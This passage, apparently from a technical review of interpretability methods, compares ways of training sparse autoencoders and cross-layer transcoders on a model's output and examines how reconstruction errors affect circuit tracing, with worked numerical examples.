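To see whether the fine-tune makes latents more useful, Karvonen applied it for 15 million tokens to SAEs from the SAEBench collection. ReLU SAEs improved substantially on sparse probing and RAVEL but got worse on SCR and TPP. TopK SAEs showed smaller and less consistent changes. They improved on SCR and TPP but got worse on RAVEL and on a test of removing knowledge from the model.

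Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP. Without them, ReLU SAEs have clear improvements and TopK SAEs have a decline on RAVEL. That decline could be real even if it is small, because in Chanin's repeated runs a difference of about 0.004 was enough to be reliable on RAVEL's disentanglement score, although one of the score's components needed 0.075.

Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs gain more because they have more to correct. They start with larger errors, and shrinkage may have led them to learn less faithful features. If so, the improvement matters less to researchers who already use TopK or JumpReLU.

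The SAEs trained fully E2E had similar CE loss to the others but did notably worse on RAVEL, absorption, SCR and TPP. Even without SCR and TPP, these results suggest that the E2E SAEs learned different and less well-separated latents. Karvonen offers two possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that KL training can't use shuffled activations, so the tokens in each batch are correlated. But the MSE-trained SAE in this comparison was also trained without shuffling, on the same text in the same order. Correlated batches can therefore explain the difference only if they harm KL training more than MSE training. Karvonen also fine-tuned TopK SAEs with 2 and with 32 sequences per batch and found only minor differences in their SAEBench scores. Batch size is therefore unlikely to be a problem for the short fine-tune, but Karvonen didn't repeat the check for full E2E training, where the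 scores had fallen most.

The other possibility is that E2E latents are more faithful to the model's computation, which may be more entangled than the latents that score well on these tests. The RAVEL scores are hard to reconcile with this explanation, because editing latents that match the model's variables should change its answers selectively. The explanation is more plausible for the absorption scores, because that test compares latents with a human category, the first letter of a word.

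*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) reports another sign that KL is a weak guide to good latents. Huang and colleagues trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B with either MSE or KL alone, and measured how interpretable the latents were and how well the best single latent identified facts about a user, such as marital status. The KL-trained SAEs stopped becoming more interpretable at around 72 million tokens, and got worse at identifying user attributes as training data increased. The MSE-trained SAEs also gained much more from having 50 active latents instead of 16. Huang and colleagues suggest that KL may be too easy to optimize, which would give the SAE less to learn from. Karvonen's fine-tune may avoid the problem because it keeps the MSE term and uses KL for only 25 million tokens.

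A small CE gap is not good evidence that an SAE has learned good latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained ReLU SAEs with SAEs whose decoder directions could move only slightly from random starting points. The restricted SAEs came close to the fully trained ones on CE loss and output KL, and sometimes did better.

### Adapting the language model to the SAE

In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark instead freeze the SAE and train the language model to work with it. They add low-rank updates to the weights of the attention and MLP blocks, then train only these updates to minimize the output KL between the original model and the adapted model with the SAE inserted. With 15 million tokens of training, this closed 30% to 55% of the CE gap for Gemma Scope SAEs, and it helped most in larger models and at low L0.

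Adapting the model was also much faster than training an SAE on KL from scratch. On Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary TopK SAE with an adapted model reached a loss of 2.57 in 12 hours, while an end-to-end (e2e) SAE took 243 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, the e2e SAE eventually reached 2.67, lower than the adapted model's 2.70. This is further evidence that end-to-end training can achieve a lower loss if it runs for long enough.

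In Karvonen's direct comparison on one TopK SAE, fine-tuning the SAE worked slightly better than adapting every layer of the model. Adapting only the layers after the SAE did much worse. Of these, the layer right after the SAE matters most. Chen and colleagues adapted it alone and got 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers. They suggest the mechanism may be reasonably simple, which fits Karvonen's rank-2 result.

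If all the adapters come after the SAE, the activation x, its reconstruction x̂ and the error between them stay the same. The method lowers the functional error only by changing how the later layers process x̂. For example, if the error is (0.1, 0) and the adapters reduce the output's sensitivity to that direction from 4 to 2, the output KL falls from 0.02 to 0.01, but the latents explain no more of the activation than before.

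Adapters placed before the SAE change the activations it has to reconstruct. Chen and colleagues allow this only for TopK SAEs, because with a JumpReLU SAE the adapters could lower the loss simply by making more latents fire.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some purposes, but argue that inserting an SAE already changes the model's behaviour and that the adapters bring it closer to the original. They also found that, with the adapters, activations after the SAE were slightly closer to the original ones, so the adapters don't seem to produce the right output through unusual computations. This is a stronger check than Karvonen made on fine-tuned SAEs.

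The adapted model with its SAE is therefore a better substitute for the original model, but the SAE itself doesn't explain the original any better. The adapters are dense weight changes that nobody has interpreted, and they made the loss worse on 37% of tokens. They also affect the model when no SAE is present. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, they lowered Gemma 2 9B's score from 70.0 to 68.8 and raised the 2B model's from 49.3 to 50.0. These changes are small, but a researcher who finds a mechanism in the adapted model still has to check that the original uses it.

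The adapters didn't clearly make the latents more useful either. On SAEBench, accuracy for sparse probing with one latent rose from 0.732 to 0.760, an increase of 0.028, which is below Chanin's threshold of 0.035. Interpretability and absorption barely changed, and the larger gains were on SCR and TPP.

The method's advantage is clearer when researchers insert several SAEs at once, because the SAEs' errors compound. With seven SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B, adapting the model reduced its loss from 7.83 to 2.78 nats.

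### Later uses of the fine-tune

For the fine-tuned SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind added a setting, β, to Karvonen's loss to control the relative weight of the KL term:

loss = (MSE + α × β × output KL) / (1 + β)

With a β of 1, the KL and MSE terms contribute equally to the loss, as in Karvonen's method. A β of 0 gives ordinary MSE training, and with a β of 3, the KL term contributes three quarters of the loss. Training with several values of β would show how much reconstruction error rises as functional error falls. Google DeepMind also used this loss for transcoders, which predict an MLP block's output from its input.

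*ScopeSAE* used KL fine-tuning as a control to support its claim that its SAEs improve the model's predictions because of the activations they train on rather than their architecture. KL fine-tuning has a different aim, since it penalizes an SAE even for correcting the model's mistakes.

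## Selecting latents by their gradient effect on the output

Gradient SAEs, introduced in 2024, keep the ordinary reconstruction loss but use the language model's gradients to choose which latents fire on each token. On GPT-2 models, they raised the CE loss slightly less than TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents (L0), and their latents steered the output much more strongly. Other methods use gradients to decide which latents to carry over between training runs, or which directions the SAE has to reconstruct. There is only weak evidence that these methods reduce the increase in CE loss at equal L0, and discarding the directions to which the output is less sensitive made the increase several times larger.

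### How gradients change the TopK choice

TopK ranks latents by pre-activation, so a weakly active latent is dropped even if the output depends heavily on it. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, change only the ranking. Let g be the gradient of the model's CE loss with respect to the activation x, and d a latent's decoder direction. The latent's slope, s, is the size of d·g, which is how fast the loss changes as x moves along d. For a positive pre-activation z, the score is

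score = z(1 + βs)

The SAE keeps the k latents with the highest scores and leaves their activations z unchanged. The product zs estimates how much the loss would change, in either direction, if a latent were switched off. Setting β to zero gives ordinary TopK.

Olmo and colleagues used a β of 100,000, but the gradient doesn't swamp the pre-activation because the slopes are tiny. Along samples of latent directions from their gradient SAE at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the slope averaged between 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁵, so a typical score is three or four times z. When β was too large, both reconstruction and the model's loss got worse.

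In this example with k = 2, a weak latent displaces a stronger one:

| Pre-activation z | βs | Score | TopK | Gradient SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1 | 6.0 | keeps | keeps |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | keeps | drops |
| 0.9 | 3 | 3.6 | drops | keeps |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1.2 | drops | drops |

If the four directions are perpendicular, the swap raises the squared error from 0.85 to 1.48. But dropping the latent at 1.2 changes the loss by an estimated 0.6 × 10⁻⁵ nats, compared with 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the latent at 0.9.

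Training can make up for some of the extra squared error. When the SAE drops a latent on a token, that latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss for that token, so the encoder and decoder learn to reconstruct x with latents that also affect the output. The loss doesn't include the model's gradients. Olmo and colleagues say that including them tends to make training unstable and compute-intensive.

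The method also needs less computation than the end-to-end training of Braun and colleagues. It uses the gradient at the original activation. That gradient doesn't depend on the SAE, so one backward pass could provide it for several SAEs.

### Results on GPT-2

Olmo and colleagues first checked that gradients can predict how changes to activations affect the loss. They added random vectors to the outputs of MLP blocks and found that a vector's length predicted the change in loss poorly. A gradient-based estimate was much more accurate, especially in later layers and for small perturbations.

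Their main SAEs had 15,360 latents and trained on about 14 million tokens at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. At a given L0, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs and raised the CE loss slightly less, and this advantage was clearer at higher L0. The loss increase also fell faster as the dictionary grew than it did with TopK SAEs. The advantage held on larger GPT-2 models, at a layer about three quarters of the way through. All of these results appear as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to read precisely, but "slightly" suggests it is much smaller than the halving that Braun and colleagues achieved over L1-trained SAEs.

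Some of the gain may come from having more live latents. At an L0 of 32, 34% of the gradient SAE's latents were dead, compared with 43% for the TopK SAE and 29% for an end-to-end SAE, so the gradient SAE had about 16% more live latents than the TopK SAE. Longer training or a stronger method for reviving dead latents might have narrowed the gap.

### Steering and interpretability

To test steering, Olmo and colleagues found, for each latent, the vocabulary tokens that its decoder direction points towards most strongly, then added the direction to activations in unrelated text and measured how much probability those tokens gained. The average gain was more than five times as large for gradient SAEs as for TopK SAEs, and other tokens gained less.

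Among 1,000 latents from each SAE, the strongest had similar effects in both designs, but the gradient SAE had fewer latents with almost no effect. A few extreme latents therefore don't explain this average. Olmo and colleagues take this as a sign that the method finds more of the model's naturally influential directions instead of creating artificially powerful ones.

However, the test favors latents that directly affect the output, because it chooses target tokens by multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix, which skips the layers in between. A latent that matters because a later layer uses it might not point towards any particular token, and so might score badly. The results therefore show that gradient SAEs are better for promoting particular words, but not necessarily for controlling more abstract behaviour, which Olmo and colleagues leave for future work.

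To check interpretability, three people rated 384 latents from gradient, TopK and end-to-end SAEs at four layers, without knowing which design each came from. They judged whether each latent had a single meaning. Gradient and TopK latents were rated about equally interpretable, and end-to-end latents slightly less so.

The raters judged only 32 latents per SAE, so they could easily have missed problems confined to a small group of latents. At an L0 of 32, the gradient SAE had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than the other designs did, although its median latent fired on only 0.24% of tokens, compared with 0.43% for TopK. Its decoder directions were also more similar to one another, which may be a sign of feature splitting, but Olmo and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was a problem.

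### What a single gradient misses

A gradient describes the effect of very small changes at one point. If the loss is flat around x but changes sharply further away, a latent can have a gradient near zero, yet dropping it from the SAE can still change the loss. Olmo and colleagues raise this concern because others had found activation plateaus in GPT-2.

For single latents, the estimate usually has the right sign. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared gradient predictions with actual ablations in four model-SAE pairs. The predicted sign was right for 91% to 97% of the ablations that had any effect. But a gradient SAE ranks latents by the size of the effect, not its sign, and it drops many latents at once, so their effects may interact.

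Output KL can't supply the gradient for selecting latents, because its slope is zero at the original activation. CE loss has a nonzero slope there, but the slope depends on which token comes next. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, every latent's slope is nine times as steep when the unlikely token comes next as when the likely one does.

This can change which latents fire. If the slopes in the earlier table came from the unlikely token, the four scores with the likely token would be 3.33, 1.27, 1.20 and 0.31. The SAE would keep the same two latents as TopK, even though x is the same. A latent's activation therefore depends partly on text that the model hasn't yet read. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) shows that small changes in encoder scores can also alter which latents an ordinary TopK SAE selects, but those scores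 depend only on x.

The dependence on the next token also complicates the comparison of CE loss. The gradient SAE's choice of latents contains information about the correct next token, which a TopK SAE doesn't have, and this could explain some of the gradient SAE's advantage. Computing the gradient for a token drawn at random from the model's own prediction would test this, because it would remove the leak. It would also tie the score more closely to KL, since for the prediction at that position, the average of (d·g)² over such draws is exactly dᵀFd, where F is the sensitivity matrix from the formula for output KL.

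The encoder of a gradient SAE needs g both during and after training, so using one requires running the later layers forwards and backwards. Olmo and colleagues found that these passes added little overhead to training on GPT-2. They are a bigger obstacle during text generation, when the next token isn't known yet.

### Keeping a core of latents between training runs

Cristina Martin-Linares and Jonathan Ling avoid this obstacle in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* by using gradients only between training runs. Their aim is a small core of latents that stay useful when the rest of a nested SAE starts again from scratch. They began with a nested SAE from SAEBench, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and repeated these steps:

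1. For each latent in the smallest dictionary, multiply its activation by its slope on a sample of tokens.
2. Summarize each latent by a high percentile of these products, such as the 99th.
3. Rank the latents and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90% of the total score.
4. Copy the encoder directions of this set into a new SAE and freeze them, reset everything else, and train again.

If five latents score 50, 25, 16, 6 and 3, the rule keeps the top three, because they account for 91% of the total and the top two account for only 75%. After seven rounds of training, the final core consisted of the 197 latents that were in the core in both of the last two rounds.

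Selecting by the 99th percentile largely restricts the core to common latents, so the core can't include every latent that strongly affects the output. A latent that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens has a 99th percentile of zero, however strongly it affects the output when it fires. These SAEs had about 65,000 latents and an L0 target of 320 outside the core, so the average latent fired on only about 0.5% of tokens.

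Martin-Linares and Ling also trained an SAE with a core of random encoder directions. It almost stopped using that core during training, whereas an SAE with the selected core kept using it. They conclude that selection by attribution is essential, but random directions are a weak control because the SAE might also have kept using directions from trained latents chosen by firing rate alone. Testing those directions would show whether the gradient contributes anything.

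The effect on reconstruction doesn't settle this either. Reconstruction error fell steadily as the latents kept accounted for more of the total score, up to 100%, though it was almost as low at 90%. Core latents could also fire without counting towards the sparsity limit. At a target of 320, the rule for adjusting the limit removed only one latent from the rest of the dictionary, however many core latents fired.

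On SAEBench, SAEs with the final core did better than ordinary nested SAEs on several tests, particularly absorption and RAVEL, but their automated interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0. A version that counted core latents towards the limit on active latents showed similar trends, so the extra active latents don't seem to explain the results. Martin-Linares and Ling don't claim a smaller increase in CE loss, so their results are stronger evidence for better-separated latents than for lower functional error.

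The evidence on stability is also limited. With targets of 20 to 80, few core latents survived from one round to the next. Many more survived at 160 and 320, while training at 640 collapsed after the first round. But each round inherited frozen encoder directions from the last, so this survival is weaker evidence of stability than independent runs finding the same latents would be. Each round also reinitialized the decoder directions and encoder biases, so even a surviving latent could change its threshold and its effect on the reconstruction.

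### Changing which errors count

A more direct approach is to change the reconstruction loss itself so that errors in sensitive directions count for more. (The gradients in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) serve a different purpose, which is to make the connections between latents sparse.)

In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) either keep a direction in the activation or discard it entirely. They average the Jacobian from a layer to the end of the model over 1,000 short prompts, then rank the directions by how strongly this average matrix transmits them. In Gemma 2 2B, they keep the top 1,536 of 2,304 directions, which they call live, and discard the other 768 as quiet. The SAE receives only the live part of the activation, and its loss measures error only in that part.

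They compared this SAE with one of the same design trained on the full activation. The table gives the loss recovered:

| Layer | k | SAE on full activation | SAE on live part | Live part without an SAE | SAE on live part, quiet part restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 40 | 98% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| 12 | 80 | 99% | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| 20 | 40 | 97% | 89% | 92% | 99% |
| 20 | 80 | 98% | 90% | 92% | 99% |

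At equal k, the SAE trained on the live part increased the loss roughly 3.5 to 6 times as much as the other SAE, though rounding makes these ratios imprecise. Most of the increase came from discarding the quiet part, since removing it without using an SAE already lowered the loss recovered by 5% to 8%. Restoring the quiet part raised the loss recovered to 99%, but this added back 768 dimensions that no latent explains.

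Directions with little effect under the average Jacobian probably matter because effects of opposite sign can cancel in the average. If moving along a direction raises an entry of the final vector in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, the average effect is zero. The matrix F avoids this problem because it uses squared effects, which can't cancel. Even a better average would be wrong for some tokens, since F changes with every activation.

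Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues found that, without an SAE, simple probes were more accurate on the live part of the activations than on the full activations. Most of this benefit disappeared with an SAE. SAEs trained on live and full activations scored similarly on probing in most settings, although the live version used more of its dictionary.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) weights errors by what a linear probe could still recover from the reconstruction, without using the model's gradients. It adds a loss term that fits ridge regressions (linear regressions with a penalty on large weights) to both x and x̂ and penalizes differences between their predictions. In a simplified case, omitting a direction with variance v adds v to the MSE but (v/(v + c))² to the new term, where c is a constant set by the ridge penalty. If c is 1, omitting a direction with a variance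 of 100 increases the MSE 100 times as much as omitting one with a variance of 1, but increases the new term only about 4 times as much. The new term therefore penalizes the loss of weak signals relatively more than MSE does.

Deshpande trained three pairs of BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, with this term used for only one SAE in each pair. L0 was about 31 in both, and MSE was almost the same. The term reduced the disagreement between probes by about 11% and lowered output KL on ordinary text by 1.0% to 2.6%. However, the model was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate with the new SAEs than with the ordinary ones on indirect object identification, a task in which it has to complete a sentence with the right person's name.

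## Error that remains when SAEs are used to trace circuits

A circuit explains a particular model behaviour as a network of latents that affect one another and the output. Tracing a circuit is a harder test for SAEs than inserting them one at a time, because it requires latents at many layers at once and each layer adds its own error. In a 2025 attempt, replacing all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with sparse latents preserved the model's top prediction on only half of the test tokens. Adding the errors back makes the outputs match exactly, but part of the circuit then consists of error nodes that nobody can interpret. Training on the model's output might shrink these nodes, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

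### How error nodes get their share of a behaviour

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) traced how Pythia-70M, a six-layer model, chooses between singular and plural verbs. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. They wrote each activation x exactly as the SAE's reconstruction x̂ plus an error vector e, and treated every latent and every error vector as a node in the circuit.

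One way to estimate a node's effect is to compare two prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", using the metric m = log P(are) − log P(is). The estimate is the change in the node from the first prompt to the second, multiplied by the slope of m with respect to that node. Suppose a latent for singular nouns falls from 3 to 0 when the noun becomes plural, and m falls by 0.5 for each unit the latent rises. The latent's estimated effect is then (−3) × (−0.5) = +1.5.

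The error node is a whole vector, so its effect is the dot product of its change and the slopes. If e changes by (−0.2, 0.4) and the slopes along those two dimensions are (1, 2), its effect is −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6. With a threshold of 0.1, both nodes enter the circuit, and the error node accounts for 29% of their combined effect.

When computing a latent's slope, the software has to treat e as a fixed number. Otherwise, since e = x − x̂, e would cancel any change the latent made to x̂, and every latent would appear to have no effect. A single slope underestimates the effects of some early nodes, so Marks and colleagues average the slopes at ten points between the two prompts' values.

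### Removing the error nodes

Marks and colleagues test a circuit by setting every node outside the circuit to its average value and measuring how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remains. A score of 1 matches the full model, and a score of 0 matches the model with every node at its average. Fewer than 100 nodes were enough to recover most of the performance when the circuits were built from latents, whereas circuits built from individual neurons needed about 1,500 neurons to recover half. This comparison favors the latents because one error node carries a whole vector and a neuron carries a single number, so Marks and colleagues repeated the test without error nodes.

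Removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited the score any circuit could reach. Removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. Both results appear as curves, with no figure given for the size of the drop. *RelP* (2025), which introduces a different attribution method, found the same contrast between the residual stream and the other two sites.

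The quality of the SAEs helps to explain this contrast. The table gives the range over the six layers, with one SAE inserted at a time:

| Site | Variance unexplained | CE loss increase |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 8–17% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP output | 1–15% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 4–15% | 0.24–0.58 |

As in *Gemma Scope*, the residual-stream SAEs raise the loss more than the others, even though they explain at least as much of the variance. The residual-stream SAE with the largest loss increase, 0.58, explains 96% of the variance.

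However, removing just a few nodes from a circuit eliminated the model's performance even when all the error nodes stayed in place, so the model seems to need both the latents and the errors for this task. In the AI Safety Camp team's later experiment on Gemma 2 2B, averaging the errors at nearly all layers cut performance on a similar task to 0.13, which suggests that this dependence on the errors isn't confined to very small models.

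Marks and colleagues also noticed that error nodes accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs, and they suggest using this share as a measure of SAE quality. This was a general impression rather than a controlled comparison. They trained all their SAEs on reconstruction with an L1 penalty, so the observation doesn't show what effect training on the model's output would have.

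### How errors build up across layers

An SAE's error is normally measured on activations from the original model. When SAEs replace activations at several layers, only the earliest one receives such activations. Each later one receives an input that has already drifted from the original by some vector δ. For small drifts, the drift after the next replacement is roughly

new drift ≈ Jδ + e

where J is the Jacobian of the computation in between, including the next SAE, and e is that SAE's usual error. The outcome depends heavily on whether J shrinks or stretches the inherited drift. Suppose each of 17 replacements adds an error of length 1, always in the same direction:

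| Each step multiplies the inherited drift by | Drift after 17 replacements |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 17 |
| 1.2 | 106 |

Errors in unrelated directions partly cancel, so with a multiplier of 1 they would add up to about 4 instead of 17. Testing each SAE on its own can't distinguish these cases, because the individual errors are the same in all of them.

Sparse latents can also enlarge a drift abruptly. For example, a JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 0.5 might normally have a pre-activation of 0.55. If the inherited drift lowers this to 0.48, the latent switches off and its contribution falls from 0.55 to zero, so a shift of 0.07 causes an error of 0.55. Training on original activations does not expose the SAE to such inputs.

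The combined damage from several SAEs can be severe. Chen and colleagues inserted seven into Llama-3.1-8B, which left the model with a loss of 7.83 nats. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found a similar pattern in an image model. Replacing the MLP blocks of only the last few layers left performance close to normal, but replacing them at all layers and on all parts of the image made it worse.

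### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

SAEs are also limited for circuit tracing because they describe the activations before and after an MLP block but not the computation inside it, where a typical latent depends on many neurons. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders to address this. A transcoder reads the MLP's input x and predicts its output y from a few active latents. Its reconstruction error is y − ŷ, so it includes any part of the MLP's computation that the latents do not reproduce. If researchers also hold the attention patterns and normalization factors fixed, each latent's effect on the pre-activations of later latents is linear, so the connections between latents are easy to calculate.

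Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its latents reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

h⁽ˡ⁾ = JumpReLU(W⁽ˡ⁾x⁽ˡ⁾)

ŷ⁽ˡ⁾ = sum over layers k ≤ l of D(k→l) h⁽ᵏ⁾

D(k→l) is the decoder that takes latents at layer k to the MLP output at layer l. The encoders and decoders for all layers train together on

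loss = Σ ‖y⁽ˡ⁾ − ŷ⁽ˡ⁾‖² + λ Σ tanh(c wᵢhᵢ)

The left-hand sum runs over layers and the right-hand sum over all latents. hᵢ is a latent's activation, wᵢ is the combined length of its decoder vectors, and c is a constant. The tanh function is nearly linear near zero and levels off at 1. Raising c wᵢhᵢ from 3 to 6 adds only about 0.005 to the penalty, so the penalty does little to shrink strong latents.

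This loss covers many layers but doesn't include the model's output. It also uses the original activations as inputs at every layer, so the CLT never trains on inputs that its own errors have altered.

### How often the replacement model agrees with the original

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on an 18-layer research model. To build a replacement model, they replaced every MLP output in the language model with the CLT's prediction, while attention worked as usual. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million latents, with 88 active per token, and an average normalized error of about 11.5%. Its replacement model gave the same top prediction as the original model on 50% of the test tokens.

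The test used short passages from a public pretraining-style dataset, and only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Excluding confident predictions probably makes agreement lower than it would be on ordinary text. But matching the top token is a loose standard, since the rest of the distribution can differ widely. Ameisen and colleagues report the 50% figure for the research model. Haiku's largest CLT had a larger normalized error, 21.7%, with 235 active latents.

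Small errors at each layer are enough to produce this result. The research model has 17 MLP blocks, and if replacing each one had an independent 4% chance of changing the top prediction, half of the predictions would stay the same. The real errors aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a layer-by-layer evaluation can look good even when replacing all the blocks together fails. Agreement rose with the number of latents and was higher for CLTs than for ordinary transcoders trained separately at each layer.

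### Adding the error back

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use a local replacement model. They add the CLT's error at each layer and token as a constant, and freeze the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values. All activations and outputs then match the original model exactly.

Adding the error y − ŷ to any prediction ŷ gives y, so the match is not evidence that the latents explain the model. Even a CLT that always predicted zero would match exactly, with the error nodes supplying all of y. Error nodes influence later nodes but receive no influence from earlier ones, so a researcher can't trace a path back past one. In one prompt, someone scrambled the spelling and capitals to try to get malware from Haiku. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so researchers couldn't tell from the circuit what had led the model to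 refuse.

The match also holds only when no activations are altered. Ameisen and colleagues altered the activation of a latent in both models and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger CLTs had lower reconstruction error but did slightly worse on this test, so a lower error doesn't guarantee that the latents interact as the model's own components do.

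### How much influence comes from error nodes

The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. For each node, the method scales the sizes of the incoming effects so that they sum to 1, then multiplies these shares along every path. Suppose the output gets 90% of its input from one latent and 10% from an error node, and that latent gets 70% from a token and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the error nodes account for the other 0.37.

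The completeness score gives partial credit by averaging the share of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. It is about 0.8 in the same example.

Ameisen and colleagues give these scores for one example prompt:

| | Completeness | Replacement | Influence of error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Separate transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

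On a larger set of prompts, switching from separate transcoders to a CLT also brought the biggest improvement, and adding latents helped less and less as their number grew.

The two completeness scores are nearly equal, so the CLT doesn't seem to explain much more of each node's input. On another prompt, its paths were shorter, averaging 2.3 steps compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders. If every step keeps the share given by the completeness score, the replacement scores should be about 0.8^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the measured scores. This rough calculation combines two prompts, but it suggests that the CLT reduces the error nodes' influence mainly because its paths have fewer steps where error can enter.

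Those shorter paths may not match the model's own computation. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, an online report of a short research project, trained CLTs on a toy model that computes logical functions in several steps. The CLTs replaced the multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations and still gave the right behaviour. Common sparsity penalties can encourage this, since skipping the intermediate latents leaves fewer active ones to penalize. The evidence that this happens in language models is only preliminary, but if it does, some of the reduction in error-node influence comes with a less faithful circuit.

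### Training across layers or on the output

Most of the multi-layer work since then still trains on reconstruction. Google DeepMind released CLTs alongside the single-layer SAEs of *Gemma Scope 2* for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. It released crosscoders for all five sizes. Each crosscoder latent reads from one of four chosen layers and reconstructs the activations at that layer and the later ones among the four. To save computation, training starts from single-layer models. The procedure chooses latents from early layers to late ones, skips any that closely resemble those already chosen, and then gradually lowers L0 to its target.

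Some of the CLTs and transcoders also have a skip connection, a matrix that adds a linear function of the MLP's input to the prediction. The skip connection lowered FVU at a given L0, but the matrix is dense, so some of the improvement comes from a component that has no latents to interpret.

On one prompt with the 1-billion-parameter model, the CLTs needed fewer latents than separate transcoders to account for a given share of the circuit's influence, so their circuit was more compact. Google DeepMind doesn't report how much influence remains in error nodes or how often a full replacement matches the original model. It describes fine-tuning on output KL only for selected SAEs and transcoders, so there is no comparison of CLTs with and without this fine-tuning.

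*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) adds corrections to transcoders and trains them jointly on each layer's FVU and on the output KL. The paper distinguishes reconstruction, which is how closely a transcoder matches its MLP, from replacement, which is how closely the whole substitute model matches the original. It argues that replacement matters more because the substitute should explain behaviour on its own. The corrections greatly lowered FVU in every model tested, but because the training combines both losses, we can't tell from this result what the KL term contributes.

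In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), a transcoder at each layer models only the difference between the base model's MLP and the fine-tuned model's MLP. The replacement model runs all the layers in sequence, so each transcoder receives activations that earlier transcoders have altered. This addresses the mismatch between training and use, but the problem is easier because the base model's MLPs still do most of the computation.

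If transcoders for all layers are trained together on the model's output, a later one can learn to correct an earlier one's mistakes, and it may then do badly when researchers replace only its own layer. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) report evidence of such fragility in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Their method splits a model's weight matrices into simple parts and trains these to preserve the output even when an adversary chooses which unneeded parts to remove. On a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, they found it more robust than end-to-end trained transcoders when the evaluation procedure differed from the one used in training. Because they were comparing their own method with its rivals on one small model, the size of the problem elsewhere is uncertain.

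### Would a lower output KL shrink the error nodes?

Output KL and error-node influence measure different things, and one can be low while the other is high. Karvonen's fine-tuning cut the CE loss increase by 20% to 50% for single SAEs, but this doesn't guarantee that error nodes have less influence in a circuit.

The plain e2e SAEs of Braun and colleagues produce reconstructions much shorter than the original activations, with little effect on the output. Suppose the reconstruction is 0.3x on every token, where x is the original activation, so the error is 0.7x. Attribution methods multiply both parts by the same gradients, so the latents get 30% of the influence and the error node gets 70%, even if the output KL is close to zero.

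Karvonen's mixed loss should largely avoid this problem, because its MSE term keeps the reconstruction's length close to that of the original activation. It is not yet known whether the loss also reduces the error nodes' influence, but a simple experiment could test this. Researchers could fine-tune a set of transcoders on the mixed loss and compare the replacement scores before and after on the same prompts. They could then run the full replacement model without error nodes and measure how often its top prediction matches the original model's.
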